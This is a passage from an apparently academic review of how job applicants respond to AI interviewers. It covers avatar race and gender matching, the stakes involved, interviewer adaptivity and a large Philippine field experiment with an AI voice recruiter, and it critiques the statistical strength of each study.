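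The same experiment can test for stereotyping and for favouritism towards one's own group, because the two predict different ratings. If applicants stereotype a female avatar as warm, men and women should both rate her as warmer than a male one. If they favour their own group, women should prefer the female avatar and men the male one. In a balanced sample, these preferences could cancel out, so a study that reports only the average rating for each avatar could miss strong favouritism. For race and sex together, the simplest form of the favouritism theory predicts that applicants will give the best ratings to an interviewer who matches them on both and the worst to one who matches them on neither.

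Some experiments with artificial agents support the idea. Lombard and Xu cite one in which people rated a robot more favourably if its name, German or Turkish, suggested their own nationality. Lau and colleagues cite another in which users placed more trust in agents that were both humanlike and from their own group. But students who identified strongly with their age group found an older-sounding AI instructor more credible, perhaps because they expect professors to be older. Applicants may likewise expect an interviewer to look a certain way, even if they don't look that way themselves.

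The weakest premise is that applicants count an avatar as a member of the group it resembles. They could instead divide participants into people and machines, which would make every avatar an outsider. Real hiring might strengthen either division, since group membership matters more when jobs are at stake.

### What real stakes could change

Dual-process theories of reasoning distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, effortful deliberation. People are more likely to deliberate when they care about the outcome and have attention to spare. An applicant interviewing for a real job cares about the outcome but has little attention to spare, so high stakes do not guarantee careful thought about the interviewer, at least until the interview is over.

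The argument for weaker stereotyping is that applicants who stop to think will realise that a designer chose the face and could have given the same software a different one. Lombard and Xu cite a 2010 experiment by Lee in which analytical people were less susceptible to a computer's flattery than intuitive people were. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested flattery rather than stereotyping and compared two kinds of people rather than the same people at low and high stakes. Knowledge of computers does not seem to reduce susceptibility in the same way. Lombard and Xu also cite a study in which more experienced users responded more favourably to flattery.

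Deliberation could also make an applicant more alert to bias. She may have read about discriminatory algorithms, and the more she wants the job, the more reason she has to look for signs of discrimination. After a rejection, she has time to think about why it happened, and if the interviewer was of another race, she could attribute the rejection to that difference.

These two arguments are compatible because they concern different responses. The same applicant could rely less on stereotypes when judging the avatar's warmth or competence and also be more suspicious that the system had stereotyped her. To observe both responses, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after the decision. Lau and colleagues measured trust only before the rejection, and fairness and perceived bias only after it, so a difference between those results could reflect the timing or the question.

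The stakes of a conversation also affect what counts as evidence of a social response. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, question the assumption that people treat AI assistants as they treat other people. They discuss a study in which users of the chatbot Jabberwacky were far more abusive than people are to one another. The researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. In a job interview, an applicant's words can harm her own chances, so she has good reason to be polite to an AI interviewer even if she regards it as a mere tool. Her politeness would therefore be weak evidence for CASA. Stereotyping is a better test because she has less to gain from it.

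The most direct test would use the same interview for everyone and randomly vary the stakes, for instance by truthfully telling half the participants that the best performers will receive a paid job.

### Why adaptivity is more than an added cue

Adaptivity differs from the cues on Lombard and Xu's list that make an interviewer seem more human, such as a face or a voice. Those cues can stay the same for everyone, but an adaptive interviewer says different things to different people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) makes the related criticism that CASA experiments typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, so the theory does not cover mutual influence between user and machine. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) likewise contrasts language models with rule-based chatbots, which could not adapt as much to a user's preferences.

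Chen and colleagues measured this two-way influence in 1,319 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They looked at function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which reflect a person's style more than the topic. They measured how similar each user message was to the assistant's previous message and to a random assistant message from another conversation. Greater similarity to the previous message suggests that the user adapted to the assistant. They repeated the comparison for the assistant's messages. The model adapted strongly at its first turn and then levelled off, while users moved toward the model gradually, mainly in their use of pronouns.

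Both calculations are necessary because a user and an assistant will sound alike even if only the assistant has changed. A study that measured the user alone could mistake the model's adaptation for the user's. The conversations were ordinary text chats rather than interviews, and matching someone's style is not discrimination. Still, if two applicants open the conversation differently, an AI interviewer may treat them slightly differently from its first reply.

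This creates a problem for experiments that change only the interviewer's appearance. Suppose 40% of applicants give a very short answer to an interviewer of another race, but 20% do so when the interviewer's race matches their own. The avatar in Lau and colleagues' study could ask a follow-up question after a very short answer, so up to twice as many mismatched applicants would face extra questions. If extra questions make people feel doubted, mismatched applicants will report more bias on average, even if applicants who received the same questions would have judged the two faces identically.

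Random assignment does not solve this, because it shows that the face caused the difference but not whether applicants were responding to the face itself or to what the interviewer said later. In the second case, an applicant who reports that the interviewer treated her differently may be right. Differences that depend only on the applicant are less of a problem for this comparison. For example, if speech recognition garbles one group's answers equally often with every avatar, showing each group equal numbers of matching and non-matching avatars will balance out the effect.

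The prompt in Lau and colleagues' experiment limited the scope for such differences by fixing the order of the questions and restricting each reply to three short sentences. But it also specified a supportive tone, and one participant was surprised by the rejection because the interviewer had praised the answers. If the model praised applicants more in one condition than in another, the identical rejection could have seemed less fair there. The opening line also had a slot for the interviewer's name. If the avatars had different names, those names could have indicated the interviewer's apparent sex or ethnicity and affected the model's manner. Lau and colleagues ran sentiment analysis only on the participants' side of the transcripts and did not test the model for bias, so they cannot rule out these possibilities.

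Researchers could start by having raters score the interviewer's turns without knowing which avatar delivered them. If the turns differed between conditions, adjusting for them statistically would not fully separate their effect from that of the face, because the applicant's reactions helped produce them. A stronger design would randomly assign both the face and the type of interviewer, scripted or adaptive. The scripted condition would isolate the effect of the face. If the effect were larger in the adaptive condition, differences in how the interviewer treated applicants could be responsible, although the adaptive interviewer might also strengthen applicants' responses to the face.

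The observations in the table would count against each theory only if researchers had ruled out differences in what the interviewer said.

| Theory | Prediction for an adaptive interviewer with real stakes | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original CASA | Applicants stereotype the interviewer automatically, whatever the stakes | Stereotyping that appears at low stakes disappears when a real job depends on the interview |
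| Learned scripts (Gambino and colleagues) | Responses change as applicants gain experience with machines | The same applicants respond identically over many AI interviews |
| Ranked cues (Lombard and Xu) | A realistic avatar produces stronger social responses than voice, and voice stronger ones than text | Text produces responses as strong as those to an avatar |
| Novelty (Heyselaar) | Social responses decline as AI interviews become ordinary | Responses stay level or grow with familiarity while the software stays the same |
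| Social identity theory | Applicants favour an interviewer of their own apparent group | Matching makes no difference, or applicants prefer a non-matching interviewer |
| Dual-process reasoning: less stereotyping | Higher stakes weaken stereotypes of the interviewer when applicants have attention to spare | Stereotyping is equally strong at high stakes, even with time to reflect |
| Dual-process reasoning: more suspicion | Higher stakes make applicants more alert to possible bias, especially after rejection | Rejected applicants suspect bias no more often when the job is real |

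## Simulated job interviews with adaptive AI interviewers

Lau and colleagues came closest to testing these predictions with a customer-support interview that varied the apparent race and sex of an adaptive interviewer. The results agree with some of the predictions and contradict others. The effects are small, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest.

### The avatar experiment

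In July 2025, Lau and colleagues recruited 228 people in Britain, Germany and the United States through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They analysed data from 215 of them, 113 white and 102 Black, with about as many men as women. Each participant met one of four avatars, assigned at random. For a Black woman, the Black female avatar was a full match, the white male avatar was no match, and the other two were partial matches. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

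After the interview, participants rated the interviewer on 27 scales, each between two opposites. Eighteen measured cognitive trust (for example, incompetent to competent) and nine measured affective trust (for example, rude to friendly). Participants also said whether they would want another interview with this AI and how comfortable they would be being interviewed by it for a real job. After the rejection, they rated the fairness of the process (procedural justice) and of the outcome (distributive justice), and said whether their ethnicity or gender might have affected how the interviewer treated them.

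About 95% of participants identified the avatar's race and sex as the designers had intended. The rejection also seems to have affected some participants even though there was no job, since between 45% and 52% of those who met each avatar said they felt negative about being rejected.

The table shows the overall trust result and every statistically significant comparison. Partial eta squared is the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

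| Outcome | Comparison | Averages | p-value | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust (1–7) | Four matching conditions | 5.44 to 5.53 | Not significant | – |
| Perceived ethnic bias (1–5) | Racial mismatch / match | 2.19 / 1.82 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Distributive justice (1–5) | No match / gender only / race only / full match | 2.90 / 2.64 / 2.62 / 2.92 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Focused gaze at the face | Racial mismatch / match | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
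| Positive wording (−1 to 1) | No match / gender only / race only / full match | 0.17 / 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Cognitive trust (1–7) | Black / white avatars | 5.64 / 5.28 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Willingness to be interviewed again (1–5) | Black / white avatars | 4.07 / 3.70 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Comfort with AI assessment (1–5) | Black / white avatars | 3.83 / 3.37 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

Matching had no detectable effect on trust, but it did affect perceived ethnic bias. The difference was 0.37 points, a little under a third of a standard deviation, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. A rating of 2 on the bias scale means "disagree", so even participants who met an avatar of another race mostly did not think their ethnicity had mattered.

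Participants who matched the avatar on both race and gender rated the distributive justice of the rejection about the same as those who matched on neither. Those who matched on only one rated it about 0.28 points less fair.

The gaze measure, called coefficient K, came from participants' webcams. Whenever the eye rests on a spot, the software records how long it stays there and how far it then jumps. It standardizes both numbers against the person's own average for the session, subtracts the jump from the duration, and averages the results:

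K = mean of [(duration − average duration) / SD of durations − (next jump − average jump) / SD of jumps]

A high value means long looks followed by small eye movements, as when someone inspects a detail, while a low value means short looks followed by large ones, as when someone scans a scene. Participants looked at the avatar's face in a more focused way when its race differed from their own. Lau and colleagues suggest that this reflects heightened vigilance, but they did not test that explanation. Longer looks do not necessarily indicate suspicion. People are known to look at faces of other races differently for reasons related to recognition, and in an Israeli study that Lau and colleagues cite, participants who looked longer at a Palestinian speaker had more positive views of the other group. Only 152 of the 215 participants provided usable gaze data.

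### How strong the evidence is

A sensitivity calculation gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a comparison between two halves of a sample at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time).

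Squaring 2.8 and dividing the result, 7.84, by the 215 participants gives 0.036, the ratio of explained to unexplained variation. Explained variation is then 0.036 / 1.036 of the two combined, a partial eta squared of about 0.035. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, which the study had 80% power to detect.

Apart from the gaze result, which came from fewer people, every significant effect in the table is between 0.020 and 0.026. If the true effects were 0.02, the study would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting each one. With this sample, an effect has to reach about 0.018 to be significant, so the published estimates, like the one from the original politeness experiment, are probably too high.

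The number of tests is also a problem. The paper contains thirteen analyses of this kind, each testing two main effects and an interaction, for a total of 39 tests. About two should be significant by chance, and seven were. But the seven are not independent, because three of them reflect favourable ratings of the same Black avatars by the same people. The smallest p-value, 0.019, would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even the three tests in its own analysis.

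The p-values are also suspiciously close together, between 0.019 and 0.040. In a study with 80% power, about three-quarters of significant results should have p-values below 0.01, but none here do. One would expect this pattern from weak effects, chance findings or both, though it does not mean that the effects are false.

Lau and colleagues measured procedural justice with seven questions but report no result for it. They also asked four questions about bias, including one about gender, but describe a result only for ethnicity. If the unreported outcomes showed no effect, the case that matching influences fairness is weaker than it looks.

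The findings about matching are less vulnerable to the quirks of individual faces than those about the Black avatars. Each combination of race and sex had a single avatar, so an effect of one face could be mistaken for an effect of race. Suppose the white female avatar happened to look unfriendly. She would count as a racial match for white participants and a mismatch for Black participants, so her unfriendliness would lower both averages about equally and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. Only a face that struck Black and white participants differently could create a false matching effect.

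The comparison between Black and white avatars has no such balancing, and it relies on only two faces of each race. The average cognitive trust ratings were 5.79 and 5.51 for the Black avatars and 5.18 and 5.38 for the white ones. If we treat the four faces as the sample, rather than the 215 people who rated them, the difference has a p-value of about 0.16. The participants trusted these two Black avatars more, but we can't tell from the data whether they would trust Black avatars more in general.

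The null result for trust does not rule out a small effect of matching, since a rough confidence interval extends about 0.3 points in either direction on the seven-point scale. Lau and colleagues conclude that perceptions of fairness and bias are more sensitive to an avatar's identity than trust is. That conclusion requires evidence that the effects differ from each other, which one significant result and one non-significant result do not provide.

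### Which predictions the results fit

The finding on perceived ethnic bias fits social identity theory. But participants did not trust matching avatars more, and those with no match did not judge the rejection most harshly, both contrary to what the simplest form of the theory would predict.

Lau and colleagues suggest that partial matches invite closer scrutiny because they send mixed signals. Their gaze data give this little support. If they were right, participants should have looked more intently at partially matched avatars, but gaze depended only on race, with no sign of an interaction (p = 0.66). However, the study measured gaze during the interview, while participants rated fairness after the rejection, so scrutiny could have begun later.

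Another possible explanation is that the avatar praised some participants more than others. Participants in the partial-match conditions spoke slightly more positively during the interview, which may have led the language model to praise them more and made the rejection seem less fair. This is speculative, and the differences in wording were small.

Greater perceived bias also did not come with lower perceived fairness. Racial mismatch raised suspicion of ethnic bias but had no overall effect on distributive justice, or how fair participants found the outcome (p = 0.997). Participants who suspect that their ethnicity influenced their treatment would normally be expected to find the outcome less fair.

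The results give little support to the idea that people automatically apply stereotypes to an avatar. Participants gave female and male avatars similar ratings for affective trust, at about 5.5, despite the common stereotype that women are warmer. They had more cognitive trust in the Black avatars, which is the opposite of what one would expect from racial prejudice and resembles the earlier finding that people rated a Black sales bot as more competent. A wish not to appear prejudiced could again explain this, or participants may simply have liked those faces.

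Neither the avatar's sex nor gender matching had a significant main effect on any outcome. This may be because all four avatars used the same voice settings, whereas the classic experiments on gender stereotypes varied the voice.

Even the finding on ethnic bias may not be a social response in CASA's sense. A Black applicant who meets a white avatar could treat it as a white person and expect prejudice from it. Or she could treat it as software and reason that a company which chose a white face for its interviewer may not have tested the system on Black applicants. She would give the same questionnaire answer in either case. A follow-up question about whether any bias came from the interviewer, the software or the employer would help separate the two explanations.

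The analysis also pools Black participants who met a white avatar with white participants who met a Black one. The history of discrimination in hiring is a good reason to expect a larger effect in the first group. The pooled average could therefore hide a substantial effect among Black participants if there were none among white participants.

Neither adaptivity nor stakes varied in the experiment, so it can't show whether adaptivity or higher stakes changed anything. Every participant met an adaptive avatar, and a scripted one with the same face might have produced the same ratings. No one met a human interviewer, so it is unclear whether people judge an avatar of another race more or less harshly than a person of another race. Everyone was rejected, so the study can't establish that identity matters more after bad news. Because pay was fixed and the job was imaginary, participants had little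 reason to worry about bias or think carefully about the interviewer. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real consequences may have altered or reduced some reactions.

### Recorded interviewers and gendered voices

An earlier experiment used a similar job but a less adaptive interviewer. *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 218 people in the US and Britain to one of six realistic avatars, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender (female, male or non-binary). All six used the same dialogue and accent.

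This interviewer's software transcribed each answer, sorted it into one of more than 45 predefined types, and chose a stored video clip to play next. The system could ask follow-up questions, and its avatar nodded and used filler phrases to cover delays. Lau and colleagues describe it as a series of pre-recorded video prompts, which understates what it could do. It lies between a scripted agent and one that composes every turn.

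Biswas and colleagues found that the avatar's race and gender made no significant difference to perceived fairness, social presence, privacy concerns or participants' sense of how well they had presented themselves. They did not analyse whether avatars and participants matched, so opposite preferences among Black and white participants could have cancelled out. The result is therefore compatible with the finding on racial mismatch.

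The result from Biswas and colleagues fits poorly with the later study's finding of higher trust in Black avatars. They chose their sample size to detect an effect of f = 0.25, or an eta squared of about 0.06, which is more than twice the size of the effects in the later study. Their test across six avatars would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an eta squared of 0.025. But low power does not fully explain the discrepancy, because their data show hardly any differences between avatars. For social presence and perception, the measure closest to trust, the test statistic was 2.1, when chance alone would produce about 5. Even if the entire 2.1 came from the difference between Black and white avatars, the p-value would be about 0.15.

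Participants' own race, however, was strongly associated with their ratings. On a seven-point scale, average perceived fairness was 6.09 among Black men and 5.94 among Black women, compared with 5.50 among white men and 5.28 among white women. Experimenters can't assign people to a race, so these differences have several possible explanations. Black participants may have compared the AI with worse experiences of human interviewers, or the groups may use rating scales differently.

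Biswas and colleagues argue that social presence explains the differences, since Black men perceived more of it and participants who perceived more tended to give higher fairness ratings. However, participants rated social presence and fairness in the same questionnaire, so someone who enjoyed the interview may have given high scores to everything.

An AI interviewer's voice may matter more than its face. Lau and colleagues cite a short 2025 conference paper by Heo, Chen and Khuu, *Exploring Gender Biases in LLM-based Voice Chatbots for Job Interviews*, which found that the gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants' language, their confidence and their ratings of the interviewer. The effect on language would matter more than the effect on ratings, because employers rarely ask applicants what they thought of the interviewer, but a scoring system processes every word they say. If an applicant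 speaks more hesitantly to one voice than to another, the choice of voice could change her score, even if the system scores identical answers equally.

A study outside hiring suggests that the effect of gender matching may depend on the social setting. Hwang and Won (2024), in *The Sound of Support*, had 178 people work with female-voiced and male-voiced agents in majority-female or majority-male teams. The same-gender voice particularly helped the performance of women in the minority. A one-to-one interview has no visible majority, which could be one reason gender matching had no overall effect in the avatar experiment. An applicant to a firm where almost all the engineers are men might respond differently to a female interviewer.

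### Experiments that vary the stakes

Several experiments have varied the stakes of an interaction with AI, but none also varied the agent's race or sex. Yanit (2025), in *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?*, tested whether people prefer an AI with a modest job title, such as "assistant", or a senior one, such as "manager". The project consisted of a pretest with 313 people, three experiments with about 300 each, and a separate survey-based model.

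In the pretest, people rated how critical several imagined tasks were, meaning how much the outcome mattered to them and how much harm a failure could do. They rated home assistance and organizing work tasks as the least critical, tutoring as intermediate, and managing credit as the most critical. For the less critical tasks, a senior title made the AI seem more humanlike, which made it seem more competent, and people were more willing to use it. For managing credit, a senior title instead made the AI seem less humanlike and less competent, and people preferred the AI with the assistant title.

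This is some evidence that social responses to machines depend on the stakes. Yanit explains the reversal by arguing that critical tasks make people feel threatened, so they rely on mental shortcuts and look for an ally. The opposing argument is that high stakes make people think harder and stereotype less. If Yanit is right, an applicant who badly needs the job may be more inclined to judge the interviewer by its face, voice or title.

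However, the design allows other explanations, because each level of criticality involved a different task in a separate experiment. People may object specifically to software with authority over their credit, and might not mind a senior AI in an equally critical task of another kind. Participants also responded to imagined services, so they had no money at stake.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, came closer to hiring and varied the AI's adaptability as well as the stakes. Of the 290 participants, 116 played job candidates who negotiated a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. The rest took part in scenarios where the AI had a motive to conceal information. The researchers instructed the AI to be more or less ready to change its strategy and style to suit the other party. They also varied its warmth, expertise, attention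 to the other party's beliefs, and transparency, which meant occasionally showing the candidate its internal reasoning.

The stakes were points. In the version labelled high-stakes, every point the candidate gained was a point the manager lost. A salary of $120,000 gave the candidate 6,000 points and the manager none, $100,000 did the reverse, and the starting date worked the same way with 2,400 points. In the low-stakes version, the best starting date was worth only 800 points to the candidate but still 2,400 to the manager. Both sides could therefore gain if the candidate accepted the manager's preferred date, losing 800 points, in return for another $5,000 in salary, worth 1,500 points.

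The two versions therefore differ more in whether cooperation is beneficial than in how much is at stake. Among the human participants, transparency had the strongest effects, while those of adaptability were not especially strong. Showing the AI's reasoning lowered the negotiation score in the high-stakes version and raised it in the low-stakes one, but in both versions it made candidates feel that they had achieved less and that the AI was less truthful. Each version had 58 candidates split across five configurations of the AI, so only about twelve people met each configuration. Cohen and colleagues caution that their method compares the strength of effects without testing each for significance.

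They also ran the same scenarios in 2,000 simulated conversations, with language models in place of the human participants. In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's assigned personality mattered most and the AI's design mattered little. With real people, the reverse was true. This is a reason not to use simulated applicants to study how people respond to an AI interviewer, even when real applicants are hard to recruit.

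*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) cites research in which candidates in fully automated, high-stakes interviews reported less control, fairness and social presence than candidates in human-led ones. Zhao and Wei note that researchers have examined two-way communication as a possible explanation for such differences. If that explanation is correct, an AI interviewer that listens and responds should reduce the gap. A study could test this by comparing a human, an adaptive AI and a scripted AI in the same interview, preferably with real applicants.

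### How adaptive an adaptive interviewer is

An interviewer that can adapt may not do so often. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one of OpenAI's real-time voice models an interview outline and had it interview 15 students about their use of AI. They classified all 428 of the model's turns.

The model asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said in only 4.9% of its turns. It paraphrased the student's answer in another 7.0% and only acknowledged it in 27.1%. Students took the paraphrases as a sign of listening but found the repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow. Although the model was instructed to ask one question at a time, it asked several in 28.7% of the turns that contained any question.

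Zhang and colleagues treat these proportions as specific to one model at one point in time, and newer models may probe more. Still, the avatar in the customer-support interview ran on a small model from the same generation, asked four set questions and usually finished in about three minutes. It may have had little opportunity to adapt. If so, the experiment was closer to a scripted interview than its design suggests, and its results are weaker evidence of what happens when an interviewer responds closely to each applicant.

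Several students brought up job interviews, though nobody had mentioned hiring to them. Their trust depended less on how well the bot conversed than on what was at stake and what the use of a bot implied about the organization. One said that the lack of human contact would leave "a bad taste in their mouth about the employer". Another thought that AI might reduce the bias that arises when an interviewer and an applicant have something in common. Social identity theory's prediction depends on people expecting a machine to favour its own group, which this student evidently did not. However, the bot had no face, and the students were giving opinions about interviews they had only imagined.

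To isolate the effect of adaptivity, researchers need to compare tailored questions with an equal number of fixed ones. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) includes such a comparison. A language model asked each participant ten broad questions and then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. One group also answered four follow-ups that were the same for everybody. The fixed exchanges were typically about a quarter shorter, so the match was imperfect. The study also concerned what a model can learn about a person, not how the person feels about the model. But the same comparison in an interview with an avatar would show whether applicants respond to tailored questions or merely to being asked more of them.

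Adaptive agents that are assigned a race may also express stereotypes about it. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support and to which they can assign a race. They told three language models to play characters of various races, without suggesting any traits, and had each character fill in psychological questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. In all three models, Asian male characters scored as more submissive than white ones. In the two models with publicly available weights, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male characters scored as more aggressive than white ones.

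Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 users of AI companions and let them try a chatbot with an assigned race. Some expected it to behave stereotypically and had mixed reactions when it did not. Others disliked overt signs of race but wanted answers that reflected a distinct culture. Companion users often choose the character's race and can leave when they like. An applicant can do neither without risking the job, so these reactions may not carry over to interviews.

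The finding about the models is more directly relevant to interviewer design. In the avatar experiment, the instructions described the interviewer's job and manner but not its race, so the designers changed the face without deliberately changing the character. If an employer instead told the language model to play a Black woman or an Asian man, the interviewer's words might change along with its appearance. A questionnaire score does not show how a character would conduct an interview, but this is easy to check by giving each version the same answers and comparing the follow-up questions.

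## Field experiments with real job applicants

In a natural field experiment, researchers randomize what happens to people during an ordinary activity, such as applying for a job. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes one with about 70,000 applicants. From March to June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company in the Philippines, used an AI voice agent in place of some of its human interviewers. The agent adapted to what applicants said, and unlike in a mock interview, the jobs were real. The exact rates given here come from the paper's August 2025 version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025).

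### An AI recruiter named Anna

The company hires customer-service staff for large American and European firms. The jobs pay roughly $280 to $435 a month, and the company does little screening before the interview. It received 70,884 applications during the experiment and randomized the 67,056 eligible ones. It assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose. About 60% of the applicants were women.

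The human recruiters and the AI agent worked from the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as commuting distance, work history and expected salary, and could ask follow-up questions. The agent called applicants by phone, introduced itself as Anna, the company's AI recruiter, and told them a human would review the recording and make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the interviewer, not of letting an AI judge applicants.

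| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI interviews led to about one extra offer per hundred applications. All three differences remain significant after accounting for each recruiter having judged many applicants. Only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to lead to more offers, while 36% had expected fewer. The 2026 version also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

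Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers mainly to better information. The AI covered 6.8 topics per interview on average, compared with 5.5 for the human recruiters. Recruiters may also have judged applicants in the AI group more leniently because they had not conducted those interviews themselves, as they had in the human group. To separate the two explanations, the company would have needed another group in which recruiters reviewed interviews by human colleagues.

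Recruiters also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test when an AI had conducted the interview. This could disadvantage some groups, such as people who speak English well but do poorly on written tests.

### How applicants responded to the AI

Applicants gave the AI and the human recruiters similar ratings for knowing the job and valuing the applicant's time. They found the conversation with the AI less natural, but no more stressful. They were also about as likely to recommend the company after an AI interview (average score 8.97) as after a human one (8.84).

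Applicants' behaviour differed more than their opinions did. They gave the AI fewer short signals of attention, such as "mhm" and "okay", than they gave human recruiters. Aharoni and Fridlund's mock interview found a similar pattern, and the result gives some support to the view that people respond socially to machines, but less than they do to one another. However, the voice agent may have left applicants fewer openings for these signals than a human recruiter would, which alone could explain the difference.

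Applicants refused to continue with an AI in 5% of the AI interviews, and the system failed in another 7%. Even so, applicants who received an offer accepted it at similar rates, 92.1% after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one.

### Reports of gender discrimination

The company invited 19,200 applicants to complete a survey, and 2,764 (14%) did. One question was "Did you feel discriminated against by the recruiter because of your gender identity?", with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers. In the AI group, 3.30% answered yes, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = 0.02).

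These rates represent 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the human group. The paper gives the totals as 1,818 and 346, but its percentages and p-value fit only if those numbers exclude the people who answered yes. The true totals would then be 1,880 and 368. On that basis, the difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.2. Reported discrimination may have fallen by much more than half or hardly at all. If two of the 22 people in the human group had answered no, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

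The survey also compared the two groups on many other questions. Jabarian and Henkel report fourteen such comparisons, counting combined scores. Three have p-values below 0.05, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Their preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), lists discrimination as one of many survey variables, without a predicted result. The discrimination finding is therefore much less certain than the one on job offers.

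Another problem is that the 1,880 survey respondents in the AI group make up 4.7% of that group's applications, while the 368 in the human group make up only 2.7%. The company may have invited different proportions of the two groups, or applicants may have responded at different rates. Either way, randomization no longer guarantees that the two sets of respondents are comparable.

If the difference is real, it has several possible causes. Some human recruiters may have treated applicants worse because of their gender. But human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, compared with about 7% for the AI. An applicant whose interview stops after two questions may suspect discrimination even if the recruiter applied the same rule to everyone. Human recruiters also met about a quarter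 of their applicants in person, while the AI always used the phone.

The word "recruiter" in the question is also ambiguous. In the human group, one person conducted the interview and made the decision. In the AI group, Anna asked the questions and a human the applicant never met made the decision, so respondents could have had either in mind. Some may have answered no because they believe software cannot discriminate.

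Perceived fairness was similar in the two groups (p = 0.68), even though one reported less discrimination. Lau and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their simulated interview.

The company randomly varied whether it sent the survey straight after the interview or after the hiring decision. This could have shown whether rejection makes applicants more suspicious, as one dual-process prediction holds. Jabarian and Henkel found no effect of timing, but the seven measures in their published comparison do not include discrimination.

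### Perceived and measured discrimination

According to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, the survey suggests that the AI interviewers avoided some of the biases that other studies have found in AI. Jabarian is more careful in the article, referring only to "reported" discrimination, which matters because the survey recorded only perceived discrimination.

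An applicant knows what the AI interviewer asked her, but not what it asked other people or how the recruiter scored their answers. To measure discrimination, researchers have to compare how the process treats equally qualified members of different groups.

The experiment's own data could come closer to a measurement. The relevant quantity is the change in the gender gap in job offers:

Change in gap = (women's offer rate − men's offer rate with AI) − (women's offer rate − men's offer rate with humans)

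Suppose women's offer rate was 1 percentage point lower than men's after human interviews and 0.5 points lower after AI interviews. The change would be 0.5 points in women's favour. Because the company assigned interviewers at random, a reliable change in the gap would show that the type of interviewer affected women and men differently. It would not show which interviewer was fairer, since the women and men who applied may have differed in their qualifications. Paired audits avoid this problem by submitting candidates who are identical except for a signal such as a name.

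The 2025 version does not report offers or perceived discrimination separately for women and men. Even with this many applicants, the experiment would have had 80% power only to detect a change of about 1.6 points or more in the gap, which is large when fewer than one applicant in ten receives an offer.

A gap in offers would also reflect the decisions of human recruiters, so to find out whether Anna treated people differently, researchers would need to look at what it said to them. Jabarian and Henkel have 34,109 interview transcripts, which they could use to test whether women and men who gave similar answers received similar follow-up questions.

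The survey also asked only about gender discrimination. Reports of it halved, but the survey did not measure discrimination over how applicants spoke English. One applicant wrote in the comments that they hoped the company would not discriminate against them for this. In customer-service jobs, which require fluency, it can be difficult to tell a fair judgment of someone's English from prejudice against their accent.

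### When applicants can choose

Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied online and 69% among those who came to a recruitment centre.

Applicants may have chosen the AI because it was convenient rather than because they expected it to treat them more fairly. Chicago Booth's article lists convenience, perceived fairness and standardization as possible reasons. The page where online applicants made their choice told them that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience, whereas a human interview would depend on the recruiter's availability. Many people who wanted a job quickly would choose the AI for that reason alone. If an applicant did not choose in time, the AI agent called to explain the options, which may also have influenced the result.

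General attitudes to AI made some difference. Among survey respondents who expected AI to be good for them at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them.

Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores (3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human). An employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes a model of this situation by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on data from the same company. In the model, employers who consider the choice hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

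The model concerns ability rather than gender or race, but the employer still judges an individual by the average of a group, as in stereotyping. This reasoning could also harm protected groups indirectly. For example, if women chose the AI more often because they expected bias from human recruiters, an employer who marked down everyone who chose the AI would disadvantage women without considering their gender.

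### Recorded interviews and who drops out

Unlike the Philippine applicants, who spoke with a human or AI interviewer, applicants in an asynchronous interview record answers to set questions without an interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this format on 3,296 people in the United States who applied for jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators from April 2024.

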